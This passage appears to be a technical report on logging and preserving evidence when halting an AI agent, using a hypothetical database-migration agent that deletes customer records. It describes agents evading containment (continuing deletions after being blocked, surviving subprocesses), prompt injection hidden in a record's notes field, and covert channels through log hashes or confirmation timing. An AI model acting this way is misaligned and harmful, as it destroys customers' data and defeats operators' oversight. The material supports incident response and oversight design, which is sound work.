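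The operating system's kernel, which handles every file and network operation on a machine, is much harder to avoid. *guardscope* (2026) uses a kernel-level record to measure which of an agent's actions a safety control checks, and finds that most deployed systems use the designs with the narrowest coverage. Its kernel-level record doesn't include the content of the operations, so in the migration it could show that the harness sent data to the old database at 14:03:06, but not that the data was a request to delete customer 4812.

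*Auditable Agents* (2026) makes a related distinction between actions that appear in a log and actions that an investigator can reconstruct from it. An entry that records a database call without its arguments counts towards coverage but is little help in repairing the damage.

For the migration, the database is the best second writer for deletions, because no deletion can happen without it. If its log includes the customer number and the request identifier, it also covers the 40 deletions made by the script. The agent should have a database account that nobody else uses, or investigators will face the same doubt as in Zhao's fourth email. The mail company can be the second writer for emails, and a proxy can be the second writer for the model's requests.

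These records have drawbacks. A proxy stores every customer record that passes through the model, so Zhao recommends keeping only the fields an auditor needs and limiting access and retention. In Dai and colleagues' tests, the proxy added about a millisecond to each call. The ledger needed only 1.08 times as much space as the logs it checked, but it took up 2.78 times as much. The extra space was used because two harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step and the team saved each version.

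### After a forced kill

If a forced kill destroys the entries in the harness's memory, the second writer may have the only record of what happened just before the halt. The proxy still has the model's last reply, with its batch of 20 tool calls, and the database's log shows which deletions took effect. Responders can use both to rebuild most of the missing entries.

Some runs in Dai and colleagues' data ended in a similar way. Of 395 unaltered logs, 20 came from runs that reached the seven-minute limit, and a few other runs crashed. The team compared the logs with the outside ledger and found 14 items that appeared only in the ledger. These were missing from the very end of logs because of a time limit or a crash.

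The gap in the proxy's coverage matters more after a halt than after a normal ending. If someone kills the harness partway through a batch, the proxy has none of that batch's results, because the harness had not yet sent them to the model. The proxy alone would show that the model asked to delete customer 4812, but not whether the deletion happened, so the database's log is the better source for the last few seconds.

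A second writer can also help distinguish a log that someone cut from one that ended because the system was halted. Dai and colleagues ran a small program that copied the harness's log to the ledger as it grew. If an entry is in that copy but not in the final file, someone removed it after the harness wrote it. If an entry is in neither but the proxy recorded the matching message, the harness probably never saved it, as happens in a forced kill. An intruder could still delete an entry in the moment before the program copied it.

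Numbering the entries is less useful when a system is halted. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) propose in *HANSARD* that outside recorders number everything passing through each channel, so that a missing item leaves a gap in the numbers. But the gap becomes visible only when the next item arrives, and no more items arrive after a halt.

Forensic investigators already compare separate accounts of the same events for signs of tampering. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a study of the agent OpenClaw, notes that a tool call that appears in the program's log files but not in its session transcript can suggest tampering. But OpenClaw produces both records, so an intruder who controls it could falsify both. The comparison is stronger when one account comes from a system the intruder doesn't control.

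A mismatch after a halt often has an innocent explanation, so responders should consider several before they conclude that someone tampered with the log.

| Harness's log | Database's log | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion sent, no outcome | Deletion present | The deletion took effect and the halt destroyed the outcome entry |
| No entry | Deletion from the agent's account | The halt destroyed the entry, the harness omitted it, the agent used another route, or someone else used the account |
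| Deletion reported as complete | No deletion | The entry is false, or the database reversed or lost the change |
| No entry | No deletion | Nothing happened in this database, provided its log is complete |

Shaw's experiments show how common innocent mismatches can be. After each run, Shaw compared the service's record with the clients' own notes of what it had told them, and found the seven lost decisions. Shaw also found 287 decisions in the service's record that had never reached the client, so a recorded approval doesn't prove that a call ran. Another 65 calls had conflicting descriptions in the two records, though Shaw says neither record is false. In those cases, the client had stopped waiting after two seconds, run the call, and noted that it had no decision, and the service recorded one afterwards.

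Shaw matched the two records by request identifier rather than by time. Responders should do the same, because the clocks on two machines may differ by more than the time between two deletions.

Zhao recommends that a company name a second writer for every type of consequential action and routinely compare the two accounts. The company then learns, before an emergency, which mismatches its systems normally produce. If responders know that the harness normally omits rejected calls or records timeouts twice, they can concentrate on the differences that began with the halt.

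## Log channels outside the halted system

The model proxy and the database's log can fill gaps in the harness's log only if the halt leaves them running. If an administrator stops the migration agent by suspending the company's cloud account, both may stop too. An *out-of-band channel* is a path for log entries that doesn't depend on anything the halt disables.

### A test for independence

To apply this definition, an engineer first lists what a particular halt disables. The list should cover the process, the machine, the credentials, the network, the cloud account and the power supply. The engineer then follows one log entry from the program that creates it to the place where someone will read it. If any step needs something on the list, the channel is not out-of-band for that halt.

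The table applies the test to six channels, assuming that the harness runs in a virtual machine. A *hypervisor* is the program that runs virtual machines on a physical computer and can observe them from outside. A *gateway* is a component outside the agent that its tool calls must pass through. The gateway and the write-once storage are in a second cloud account at another site. "Yes" means that the channel can still take new entries.

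| Channel | Process killed | Machine shut down | Credentials revoked | Network cut | Cloud account suspended | Power lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local file written by the harness | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Helper process on the same machine | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, to the local disk | No | No |
| Remote syslog | Yes, from other programs | No | Yes, if it has its own credentials | No, entries wait in a queue | No | No |
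| Recorder in the hypervisor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Gateway log in another account | Yes | Yes | Yes, including refused calls | Yes, but no calls reach it | Yes | Yes |
| Write-once storage filled by the harness | No | No | Yes, if the upload has its own credentials | No | No | No |

Write-once storage does badly here only because the harness writes the entries to it. The storage keeps every entry it has already received under all six halts. If the gateway wrote the entries instead, the storage's row would match the gateway's.

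The gateway works best because it shares the least with the agent. Like any second writer, though, it misses actions that don't pass through it, such as a script changing files on the agent's own machine. A helper process on that machine could record those changes, so the two channels complement each other.

Some dependencies are hard to find on a diagram. The log server may check each sender's identity with the sign-on service that responders have just disabled, or the sender may need a name server that isolation has cut off. One way to find them is to halt a test copy of the system while the log writer sends one numbered entry a second, and see which entries arrive.

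### Sending entries to another machine

Syslog is a standard for passing log entries to a logging service, which can forward them to another machine. Its oldest transport, UDP, sends each entry as a separate packet and doesn't confirm that it arrived. If the network drops 1% of packets, the receiving machine misses about 18 of the migration agent's 1,800 entries a minute, and neither side reports an error.

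TCP, a more reliable transport, resends whatever the receiving machine does not acknowledge. But the acknowledgement comes from that machine's operating system, not its log program. If the machine crashes before the log program has read the acknowledged entries, they are lost, and the sender does not resend them. With RELP, a protocol designed for logs, the log program confirms each entry, and the sender keeps a copy until then. If a confirmation is lost, the sender resends the entry, and investigators can recognize the duplicate if the entries are numbered.

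A reliable transport also needs somewhere to keep unsent entries. At 30 entries a second, a queue of 10,000 entries in memory fills in five and a half minutes. The forwarding program must then discard entries or make other programs wait. At the same rate, a one-gigabyte queue on disk lasts about 18 hours if each entry is 500 bytes. Before wiping the machine, responders should copy that queue, or reconnect the machine only to the log server and let the queue empty.

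### Isolation that keeps a sensor connected

Companies install endpoint security tools on laptops and servers to detect attacks. Many offer a partial halt called isolation. When a responder isolates a machine, the tool's *sensor*, a program already running on it, blocks all traffic except its own link to the tool's servers. Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint and CrowdStrike's Falcon both work this way.

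In the migration, isolation would cut the harness off from the databases and the model, while the sensor continued to report which programs started and which files changed. Like a kernel-level record, the sensor's reports would probably lack the content of the agent's requests. To keep receiving that content, the company would have to set up an exception before an incident that also allows traffic to its log server.

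The sensor runs on the same machine as the agent, so a program that gains full control of the machine can stop the sensor or feed it false data. Isolation may also cut the sensor's link, for example by blocking a company VPN that carries all the machine's traffic. A firewall outside the machine is harder for the agent to defeat, but an administrator has to create an opening in it for the sensor.

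### One-way links

A *data diode* is a link that physically carries data in only one direction. A typical design is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a light detector at the other. Power plants use data diodes to send out readings without giving outsiders a path to the controls. If the agent is on the sending side and the log server is on the receiving side, an intruder who controls the agent can send bad entries but cannot browse the server or see the result of an attack on it.

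Acknowledgements can't cross the link either, so the sender has to allow for losses in advance. It can repeat each entry or add redundant data that lets the receiver rebuild missing packets. The migration log needs only 120 kilobits a second, so sending every entry ten times would take 1.2 megabits a second, which is little for a modern link. Spreading the copies over several minutes protects against short outages, because a receiver that is down for a minute misses only the copies sent in that minute.

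With a diode, the harness can't tell whether the log server is working, so a company cannot also require the harness to refuse any call whose entry the server hasn't confirmed. Someone on the receiving side has to watch for missing heartbeats and trigger the stop by another route. The receiving side also has to give the receipt for a final anchor directly to the responders.

### Write-once storage

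Cloud object storage keeps data as whole files, and most providers offer a write-once setting that blocks changes and deletion until a set date. Amazon's version, S3 Object Lock, has two modes. In governance mode, an administrator with a special permission can shorten the period or delete the file. In compliance mode, nobody can, including the account's owner, though closing the account still removes the data. An agent that has obtained such an administrator's keys could therefore delete a log stored in governance mode, but not one stored in compliance mode.

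The lock protects only entries that have reached storage. A log writer normally uploads a log in pieces, so entries waiting for the next upload are at risk, just as entries waiting to be flushed are. Uploading every second keeps the number of waiting entries low but creates 86,400 files a day.

A locked log can also become hard to find or read. If someone deletes a locked file in the ordinary way, the storage hides it but keeps the old version, so an investigator has to request all versions to find it. If the encryption key belongs to the halted account, disabling the key makes the log unreadable even though the data is still there. The lock also applies to data uploaded by mistake. If the harness accidentally uploads customers' full records, the company cannot remove them until the lock expires.

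A separate account with different administrators and its own encryption key reduces most of these risks. The log writer's credentials should let it add files but not read them back or change the retention date. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), a White House memorandum to US federal agencies, has agencies at its highest maturity level retire old logs through "two-gate approvals". A company could likewise require two people to approve any change to a log's retention.

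### When the operating system fails

Every channel on the agent's machine needs a working operating system. When the kernel meets an error from which it cannot recover, it stops everything, including the program that would have logged the error. Linux has several tools for saving evidence at that point:

- *kdump* keeps a small second kernel in a reserved part of memory. After a crash, the second kernel starts without clearing the rest of memory, copies it to a disk or another machine, and restarts the computer.
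- *pstore* saves the last kernel messages in a small area that survives a restart.
- *netconsole* sends kernel messages to another machine by UDP as they appear. It uses little of the normal networking software, so it can often get a message out during a crash.
- A *serial console* carries the same messages over a separate connection, often through a small management computer built into the server.

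Kernel messages rarely describe an agent's calls, but they can show why a harness stopped, for example because the kernel killed it when memory ran out. kdump can also save the agent's working context, since it can copy the harness's memory. An administrator can deliberately crash the machine to halt the agent and preserve its context in one step. Red Hat's usual settings leave out ordinary programs' memory to save space, so the company running the agent must change them beforehand.

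Copying 64 gigabytes of memory at 200 megabytes a second takes more than five minutes, and a power cut erases anything not yet copied.

### Flight recorders

Aircraft designers have a harder problem, because an emergency can remove every source of power on board. On 29 December 2024, Jeju Air flight 2216, a Boeing 737-800, crashed at Muan in South Korea, killing 179 of the 181 people on it. Airliners carry a flight data recorder, which stores readings from the aircraft's systems, and a cockpit voice recorder. According to Good Morning America's coverage of the South Korean investigators' preliminary report, both recorders stopped at 08:58:50. The plane hit an embankment at 09:02:57, so the last four minutes and seven seconds are missing.

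The US safety board examined the recorders and confirmed the four-minute gap, according to ABC News' *Black boxes from South Korea plane crash*, but the South Korean transport ministry could not immediately explain it. AVweb's *Last Four Minutes Of CVR, FDR Data Missing From Jeju Crash* gave a total loss of electrical power as the leading theory, because the plane's automatic position broadcasts stopped at the same time. Sim Jai-dong, a former ministry investigator, suggested in The Nightly's *Jeju Air black box data missing from last 4 minutes before crash* that even the backup power may have failed.

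Receivers on the ground collected the position broadcasts, so the crash could not destroy that record. But the transmitter was on the plane, and if the theory is right, it failed with the recorders because it needed the same power. The control tower's recordings did not depend on the plane's power, and investigators combined them with data from both recorders to reconstruct events to the second, as described in Asia Business Daily's *'Jeju Hanggong Chamsa' Passenger Plane's Black Box Stopped*.

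US design rules for airliners require the voice recorder to have an independent power source in case power is lost. The source must run the recorder and a cockpit microphone for 10 minutes, give or take one (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). The current rule for helicopters, published on eCFR, has the same wording. The US safety board had asked for the source to be located with the recorder and to switch on automatically whenever the recorder's normal power stops, whether from a fault or a normal shutdown, according to a 2008 Federal Register document on GovInfo. It also wanted existing airliners refitted by 2005.

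Regulators required less than that. US operating rules apply the requirement to airliners built from April 2010, and the text reproduced by CustomsMobile exempts some planes with 20 to 30 seats. The Jeju plane was built in 2009 and flew under South Korean rules. It had no independent power supply for its recorders, according to media reports cited by The Korea Times (2025).

The US rule requires at least nine minutes of power, more than twice the length of the gap, but only for the voice recorder and microphone. With that power, investigators could have heard the pilots but would still have lacked the flight data recorder's readings. A company planning a backup channel for an agent also has to choose what to send, because a small channel can't carry everything. A sensible minimum would be the entry about the stop, the identifiers of unfinished calls and the final entry count, which take up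 very little space.

The US rule also requires that no single electrical failure outside the recorders disable both of them, but several failures can share one cause. Investigators found feathers and bird blood on both of the Jeju plane's engines. Engines drive an airliner's main generators, though the preliminary findings do not establish that the recorders lost power because of bird strikes. Similarly, if one log channel survives revoked credentials and another survives network isolation, a responder who uses both halts at once may disable both channels. Engineers should therefore apply the independence test to the combinations of halts that responders use.

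A recorder that runs for too long can destroy evidence. Cockpit voice recorders overwrite their oldest sound, so the US rule requires an automatic way to stop the recorder and disable erasure within 10 minutes after a crash. An agent's log that deletes old entries when it is full can lose evidence in the same way. Heartbeat messages of 500 bytes, written once a second after a halt, would replace everything else in a 100-megabyte log in a little over two days. The halt should turn off automatic deletion but keep the log writer running.

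### CISA's logging architecture

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its *Logging Reference Architecture*, a guide for civilian federal agencies, on 20 August 2026. The agencies had to submit logging plans based on it by 18 November. CISA also encourages local governments and critical infrastructure operators to measure their logging against it, according to Edwards's *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture* (2026).

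CISA describes logging infrastructure as "a security-critical capability whose compromise can blind detection, corrupt evidence" and undermine later decisions (quoted in Zorz, 2026, *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*). CISA sees benefits in central storage, but considers a central store that loses context, adds long delays or becomes a "fragile chokepoint" worse than a distributed one with strong common rules. It also warns against letting a security analytics platform hold the only lasting copy of an event, because the platform may lose detail when it processes incoming entries. For the migration, this is a reason to keep the gateway's original entries as well as the searchable copy.

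CISA distinguishes between data that analysts can search immediately, data they can retrieve with some preparation, and immutable data kept as evidence. Vought's memorandum, which ordered the architecture, requires agencies to keep logs searchable for at least six months and retrievable for a year. An agent's log could normally stay under ordinary retention, but the entries from around a halt could be moved to immutable storage right away.

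*CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026) says the architecture favors durable transport in which the sender and receiver do not depend directly on each other. Barmettler's company sells assessments based on the guidance. For devices that can't log on their own, CISA accepts collection at a gateway and *store and forward*, in which equipment holds entries until it can send them. For AI systems, CISA asks agencies to log prompts, outputs, and agents' decisions and actions. It also asks for automatic checks that detect a degraded log before an incident exposes the problem.

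Vought allows agencies to leave logs where systems create them, provided that the agency's main security center has ready access. But if the center reads a machine's log over the network, it loses access when responders isolate that machine during a halt, which is when it needs the log. Agencies can avoid this by sending a copy elsewhere while the machine is running.

### When the channel becomes a way out

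A log channel that stays open during a halt makes the halt incomplete. The conditions for exempting log writes limit how much data can leak out through the log, but they do little to prevent an outsider from sending the agent instructions along the return path.

An attacker who controls the log server can send messages to the agent by varying the timing of confirmations, with a quick one standing for 1 and a slow one for 0. At 30 confirmations a second, the attacker could send up to 13.5 kilobytes an hour, which is several pages of instructions. A data diode removes this path. If the company needs confirmations, the log writer should receive them under its own account and hide their timing from the agent.

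Many endpoint tools let responders run commands on an isolated host through the sensor's link, which isolation leaves open. This helps them collect evidence, but anyone who takes over the tool's control console can also run commands on every machine with a sensor.

A diode does not reduce the outward leak, because it lets data flow outward. Fixed formats reduce the leak if the software enforces them. GCVE's *GHSA-MXVW-9W3G-HMRQ* (2026) describes a flaw in Apache ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates other software, whose audit log used a special character to separate fields. An outsider could put that character in a username, and programs reading the log would treat the rest of the name as new fields. The outsider could then make a failed operation appear successful. Logging software can prevent this by encoding every value before writing it.

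Free text is a further risk if a language model reads the log, because an entry could contain instructions aimed at that model. Restricting entries to set codes and numbers also leaves an attacker much less room to write such instructions. Zorz notes that CISA treats the output of AI tools as derived data rather than as a record of events, and wants people to review consequential actions.

Investigators still want the full text, so the company can split the record. Full entries and the working context stay inside the isolated zone, encrypted so that only the responders can read them. The narrow channel carries the operation, the customer number, the request identifier, and hashes that responders can later use to check the full log.

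The hashes need a separate limit, because a hash looks random and a compromised log writer could replace it with 32 bytes of stolen data. If every entry included a hash, the log writer could leak about 3.5 megabytes an hour this way at 30 entries a second. If it sends only the latest hash of the chain once a minute, the hash field can leak at most 1.9 kilobytes an hour, and the hash still covers every entry up to that point.

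## Preserving evidence while containing an incident

The migration agent's working context is the best evidence of why it acted, but responders have to copy it from a machine where the agent may still be doing damage. Killing the agent first stops the harm but loses any context that isn't saved elsewhere, while copying the context first gives the agent time to delete more customer records.

Suppose the machine has 8 gigabytes of memory and the copying tool reads 200 megabytes a second, so a full copy takes 40 seconds. If half of the agent's ten calls a second are deletions, it can delete another 200 customers in that time. Few companies would accept that loss to keep the context, but they can usually avoid it. Revoking the agent's database access stops the deletions and leaves the harness's memory intact, so responders can copy it before killing the process. Portland State University's course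 page *Incident Response* gives the same order for any compromised machine: isolate it, copy the data that will vanish soonest, and only then remove the cause.

Choosing between containing an incident immediately and preserving evidence first is harder when responders don't know every route the agent can use, or can stop it only with a forced kill. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-61, the main US government guide to handling security incidents. Its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), asks responders to balance quick recovery against the need to observe the attacker or investigate more thoroughly. It rates containment and preserving evidence as high priorities but doesn't rank one above the other.

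NIST warns against delaying containment on purpose, because the delay gives an intruder time to gain more access or break into other systems. Some organizations do this by redirecting the intruder to an isolated system and watching what the intruder does there. NIST says the response team should consult the legal department first.

Responders are also under pressure to act faster. NIST suggests automating some containment, for example with software that halts an infected *container*, a sealed-off environment that an operator can create and discard in seconds. In December 2026, CISA called for faster containment of intrusions involving AI agents (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*). An automatic halt leaves no time to collect evidence by hand, so a company that uses one has to automate the collection too.

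### What to collect first

*Volatile* data disappears when a computer loses power, or simply as time passes. Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, advise responders to start with the most volatile data and work towards the least. They give this example of an *order of volatility* for a typical computer:

1. The processor's registers and cache
2. Memory, including the tables of running processes and network routes
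3. Temporary file systems
4. Disks
5. Relevant logs on other machines
6. The physical configuration and network layout
7. Archives, such as backup tapes

The order in which a responder copies the memory and the disk matters because copying is slow. At 200 megabytes a second, a one-terabyte disk takes 83 minutes, and the memory keeps changing during that time if the disk is copied first. Copying the memory first delays the disk copy by 40 seconds.

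NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (2006) gives a more detailed order for collecting the data that a shutdown would erase. Network connections and login sessions come first, because they can time out or close at any moment. Memory, running processes, open files, network settings and the system clock follow. In the migration, the connections matter because the database will cancel any unfinished transaction whose connection drops.

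NIST tells responders to weigh each source's likely value and the effort of collecting it, as well as its volatility. Processor registers are at the top of Brezinski and Killalea's list, but they would help little in explaining an agent's decisions, so collecting them isn't a good reason to delay copying the working context.

Brezinski and Killalea also want responders to finish collecting evidence before they start analyzing it. This is difficult with an agent because its context is readable text, and responders are tempted to search it for the bad instruction while other evidence expires.

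### Live collection and powering off

Responders can collect volatile data only from a machine that nobody has shut down or restarted since the incident. But examining a live machine changes it. A program that copies memory also uses some, which overwrites part of the evidence. Malicious software on the machine can also feed false data to the responders' tools. NIST recommends running trusted tools from read-only media, as do Brezinski and Killalea, but neither source considers this a complete defense against an intruder who has altered the kernel.

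NIST's forensic guide describes two ways for a responder to turn off a machine. In an orderly shutdown, the operating system closes open files, deletes temporary ones, and may clear the swap file, which holds data that did not fit in memory. The shutdown can also trigger a malicious program that removes its own traces. Pulling the power cord keeps the temporary and swap files but may corrupt files that were open. NIST recommends pulling the cord from the computer rather than the wall, because the wall end may be plugged into a backup battery.

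An orderly shutdown of the migration harness saves its last 50 log entries, but it may also delete the temporary files where the agent held customer records while moving them between the two databases. The harness should therefore be able to write its log entries to disk on command without exiting.

Memory is easier to preserve on a virtual machine. An administrator can pause the whole machine through the hypervisor and save its memory to a file. No copying tool runs inside the machine, so nothing overwrites the memory, and malicious software inside it cannot interfere unless it has also compromised the hypervisor. Pausing also means the copy captures a single moment, whereas a 40-second copy of a running machine mixes data from the beginning and end of that period, so the working context in it may be inconsistent.

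A company whose agent runs on a provider's hosted service usually has no access to the hypervisor, so it depends on whatever the provider can export. Pausing the machine also causes other systems to close their connections to it soon after it stops responding.

NIST notes that disconnecting a machine from the network can preserve evidence by stopping outsiders from altering it. But Brezinski and Killalea warn that disconnection can also trigger "deadman switches", programs that erase evidence when they detect that the machine is offline. Responders should check for such programs, and for tasks like the one in Lu's example, before they isolate or pause anything.

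### Chain of custody

A copy of the agent's memory is useful in a dispute only if the company can show that nobody has altered it. A *chain of custody*, which is a continuous record of who held each piece of evidence and what they did with it, helps show this. Brezinski and Killalea say it should record who found the evidence, where and when they found it, who examined it, how they stored it, and how each handover took place. NIST's forensic guide suggests making one person, the evidence custodian, solely responsible for labelling and documenting everything.

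For the migration agent's memory, the record might look like this:

| Time | Who | Action | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:04 | Capture script, started by the first responder | Saved the machine's memory to a file | Computed and recorded |
| 14:10 | First responder | Moved the file to write-once storage | Matches |
| 15:30 | Evidence custodian | Made a working copy for the analysts | Matches |
| 10:00 the next day | Evidence custodian | Gave an outside investigator a copy on an encrypted drive | Matches |

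The analysts use only the working copy, because opening files can change the times recorded on them. If the analysts damage the working copy, the custodian makes another from the stored file.

A hash is stronger evidence for a disk copy than for a memory copy. An investigator can hash the original disk again months later and compare the results, provided that nobody has written to it. The original memory cannot be rechecked this way because it changes as soon as the machine resumes and is lost when the machine stops. The hash of a memory copy therefore shows only that the file has not changed since the capture. To show that the capture was sound, responders need a record of the tool, its version, the exact command and the time. NIST recommends a script that logs these details as it runs.

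The responders should also record how far each machine's clock is from the true time. If the harness's clock is four seconds fast, it will log a deletion made at 14:03:05 as 14:03:09. If the system was stopped at 14:03:07, the deletion will wrongly appear to have happened after the stop.

Full custody procedures take effort, and NIST's 2025 guide acknowledges that responders may not follow them for every incident. The older forensic guide advises preserving evidence whenever it is unclear whether it will be needed. This rule is better for an agent incident because nobody knows in the first few minutes whether a customer will sue, and hashing an 8-gigabyte file takes less than a minute.

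### Evidence from an agent

An agent leaves evidence in more places than the forensic guides list. The table ranks the evidence from most to least volatile, assuming the harness runs in a container inside a virtual machine. The lifetimes are rough and depend on how the company has set up its systems.

| Evidence | Usual lifetime | How to capture it | What destroys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working context and unsent output | Until the harness exits or shortens the context | Pause the virtual machine and save its memory | A forced kill, a power cut, or restoring a snapshot |
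| Running subprocesses | Seconds to hours | List each with its parent, arguments, open files and connections, then save memory | Killing the process group or shutting down |
| Temporary container files | Until someone removes the container | Copy the container's files or take a disk snapshot | Removing or replacing the container, or an orderly shutdown that cleans up |
| Credentials in use | Minutes to months | Record each credential's identifier, permissions, holder and expiry, but not the secret itself | Deleting the account instead of disabling it |
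| Delegated and scheduled jobs | Until they run or expire | Export the definition and the name of whoever created it | Deleting the job to cancel it |
| Shared message stores | Until another program reads the message, or a set number of days | Stop the readers, then copy the messages | Purging the queue, or leaving the readers running |
| Model and tool versions | Until the next update | Record version numbers and settings, and save the tools' code and descriptions | Rolling back the model or patching a tool |
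| Provider-side call logs | Days or weeks, depending on the contract | Ask the provider to preserve them, and list the request identifiers | Closing the account, or waiting too long |

A deadline can change this order. A scheduled job due in two minutes needs attention before a container that will last all day.

The working context should be saved first because it is easily lost and can show what kind of incident occurred. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (*AI Incident Management*, 2026) proposed separating attacks on AI systems from harm caused by misuse or malfunction. If the context shows that the notes field in one customer's record contained a hidden instruction to delete the old copy first, the migration incident was an attack, and the company should look for whoever wrote the note. If the context contains no such instruction, the agent may have gone wrong by itself,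 and the company should examine the model and its original orders.

Pausing an agent doesn't permanently protect its context. Many harnesses shorten a long context by replacing older parts with a summary, so resuming the agent may erase the passage that misled it.

Subprocesses need their own entry in the table because pausing only the harness leaves them running. If responders kill the harness instead, Linux gives any surviving subprocesses a new parent, so the process list no longer shows that the agent started them. Pausing the virtual machine freezes the harness and its subprocesses together and preserves that evidence.

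*Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2026) lists six kinds of credentials that AI systems create: service accounts, API keys, OAuth tokens, trust between agents, pipeline credentials and orchestration secrets. Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, reports that these never appear in companies' inventories for incident response. Without an inventory of them, responders cannot tell what the agent could reach or how to revoke its access.

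Lambros, of the security company Zenity, argues in an abstract for the same workshop that responders should contain an agent by its authorizations instead of its network location (NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*). For example, the second agent in the migration, which corrects addresses, may hold a token that the first one gave it, and unplugging the first agent's machine would not affect that token.

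Many message queues delete a message once the receiving program acknowledges it. If one agent has sent instructions to another through such a queue, the second agent gradually erases them as it keeps working. Responders should stop the second agent before copying the queue.

Model versions matter because investigators may want to rerun the agent. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), notes that a model generally won't give exactly the same output twice from the same input, so it asks companies to keep the raw outputs as well as the prompts and settings. Lambros makes the stronger claim that forensics on agents will "collapse" unless, before the incident, the company has captured what it needs to reproduce a run.

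Reruns can't recover the original output, but they can test a suspected cause. If the model starts deleting early in 30 of 100 reruns with the original context, and in none of 100 after investigators remove the suspicious note, the note was very probably part of the cause. The investigators should use simulated tools so that the reruns don't affect real customers. They also need the original model version, but CoSAI's suggestions for containment include rolling back to an earlier one. Unless someone records the original version before the rollback, nobody will know which model to test.

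### Official and industry guidance on AI incidents

According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the May workshop drew more than 400 participants, and its report lists evidence collection and an update of SP 800-61 among the areas for future work. It is still unclear how much existing guidance needs to change. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, asked participants which incidents would justify new advice. Lambros says that the usual stages of incident response still apply to agents but that each has a specific weakness. Perry, head of incident response at the security company CrowdStrike, describes AI infrastructure as short-lived and often unlogged, so established methods fit it poorly.

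Saul mainly objects that companies improvise containment. He says killing an agent can corrupt the systems that depend on its work, and containment may do more damage than the attacker. He wants companies to list the options for each AI component beforehand, along with the harm each would do to the business and who may accept that harm. His slides give no case counts, so they don't show how often containment causes such damage. The list is still a good idea, and a company could add a column for the evidence each option destroys.

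CoSAI comes closest to setting an order, calling for "forensic copies before containment". But its containment measures for systems with memory include resetting that memory and purging the conversation history, which would destroy the working context if the copy failed or nobody made it. Its containment advice also sets no limit on how long copying may delay the halt. If an agent is deleting customer records, responders should disable its tools before copying anything. This is CoSAI's containment measure for agents, and it destroys very little evidence.

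NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary guidance for organizations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision. The agencies use the term "super intelligence agents", but they define it as a generative model with software that gives it tools, which also fits the migration agent. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on the isolated environments used to test models.

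The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed. The migration would fall outside this definition if it resulted from a hidden instruction in a customer's record, which is another reason to save the working context. The agencies list evidence collection as practice 5 and shutdown as practice 6, but organizations don't necessarily have to follow that order, because the agencies want them to apply the practices continuously throughout an incident.

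Two of the agencies' technical recommendations make evidence harder to keep unless developers plan for it. The agencies favor single-use infrastructure where possible, which prevents an agent from leaving something behind for a later run. But automatically discarding each environment also deletes its temporary files. The agencies also want rapid ways to terminate an agent and a policy that software can enforce automatically. Developers who adopt both recommendations should have the system keep the environment whenever a run ends abnormally, and save its memory before removing the environment.

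Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, says that poor records can also lead responders to suspend a whole system when a narrower stop would have been enough, because they cannot see how far the incident has spread. A broad suspension is more likely to shut down log channels and erase memory, so a company with few records before an incident may have even fewer after it.

### An order of steps for the migration

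Suppose an operator presses stop at 14:03:07. The harness runs in a virtual machine, and the log writer has its own credentials. The response could proceed as follows:

1. Disable the agent's database account, end its open sessions, and block its other tool calls. Ending the sessions is necessary because disabling an account often stops only new logins. The harness keeps running and logs each refusal.
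2. Check for tasks that start when the agent falls silent. Export the definitions of the nightly job and any other scheduled work, then disable them. Withdraw the second agent's access and stop it from reading the queue.
3. Flush the log, write the closing entry, and send the final anchor.
4. List the network connections, login sessions and running processes. Pause the virtual machine and save its memory, which takes 40 seconds.
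5. Take a snapshot of the machine's disk, including the container's temporary files.
6. Copy the message queue, the databases' logs and the records of the agent's permissions. Write down the model and tool versions, and ask the model provider to preserve its call logs.
7. Hash every item as it arrives, move it to write-once storage, and open a custody record. Make working copies for the analysts.
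8. Take snapshots of both databases in their damaged state, then start the repairs with customer 4812.
9. Destroy the paused machine and delete the agent's credentials.

Software can carry out the first three steps within seconds. It should start the first without waiting for the others, because the agent can delete five customers every second. If the first two steps have worked, the later ones can take an hour or more without further harm to the databases.

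Responders should check that they have blocked all of the agent's access to the database. If the old database's log shows another deletion by the agent at 14:03:20, the agent still has a route that nobody blocked. The person on duty should then cut the virtual machine's power immediately, even if the memory copy has not begun. The company has to give that person the authority in advance, since the agent could delete hundreds more customers' records during a call to a manager.

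Much of the evidence would survive the power cut in the model proxy's copy of the working context, the entries already on disk, and the databases' logs. But the cut would erase the subprocesses' memory, which may hold the only record of how the agent got around the block.

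## What law and standards require of stops and logs

An operator who cuts the power to stop an agent may destroy evidence that a regulator later asks for. Whether that breaks the law depends on what the agent does. The European Union's AI Act has binding rules on logging and stopping, but only for systems it classes as *high-risk*. Some are used for sensitive purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as scoring people's credit or screening job applicants. Others are products, or safety components of products, covered by laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices.

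The migration agent is probably not high-risk, because moving records between databases is not a listed use. It would be high-risk if the company were a lender and the agent also scored customers' credit. The Act puts duties on the *provider*, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and on the *deployer*, which uses it. A lender that builds an agent for its own use is both.

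### Duties to log, stop and keep logs

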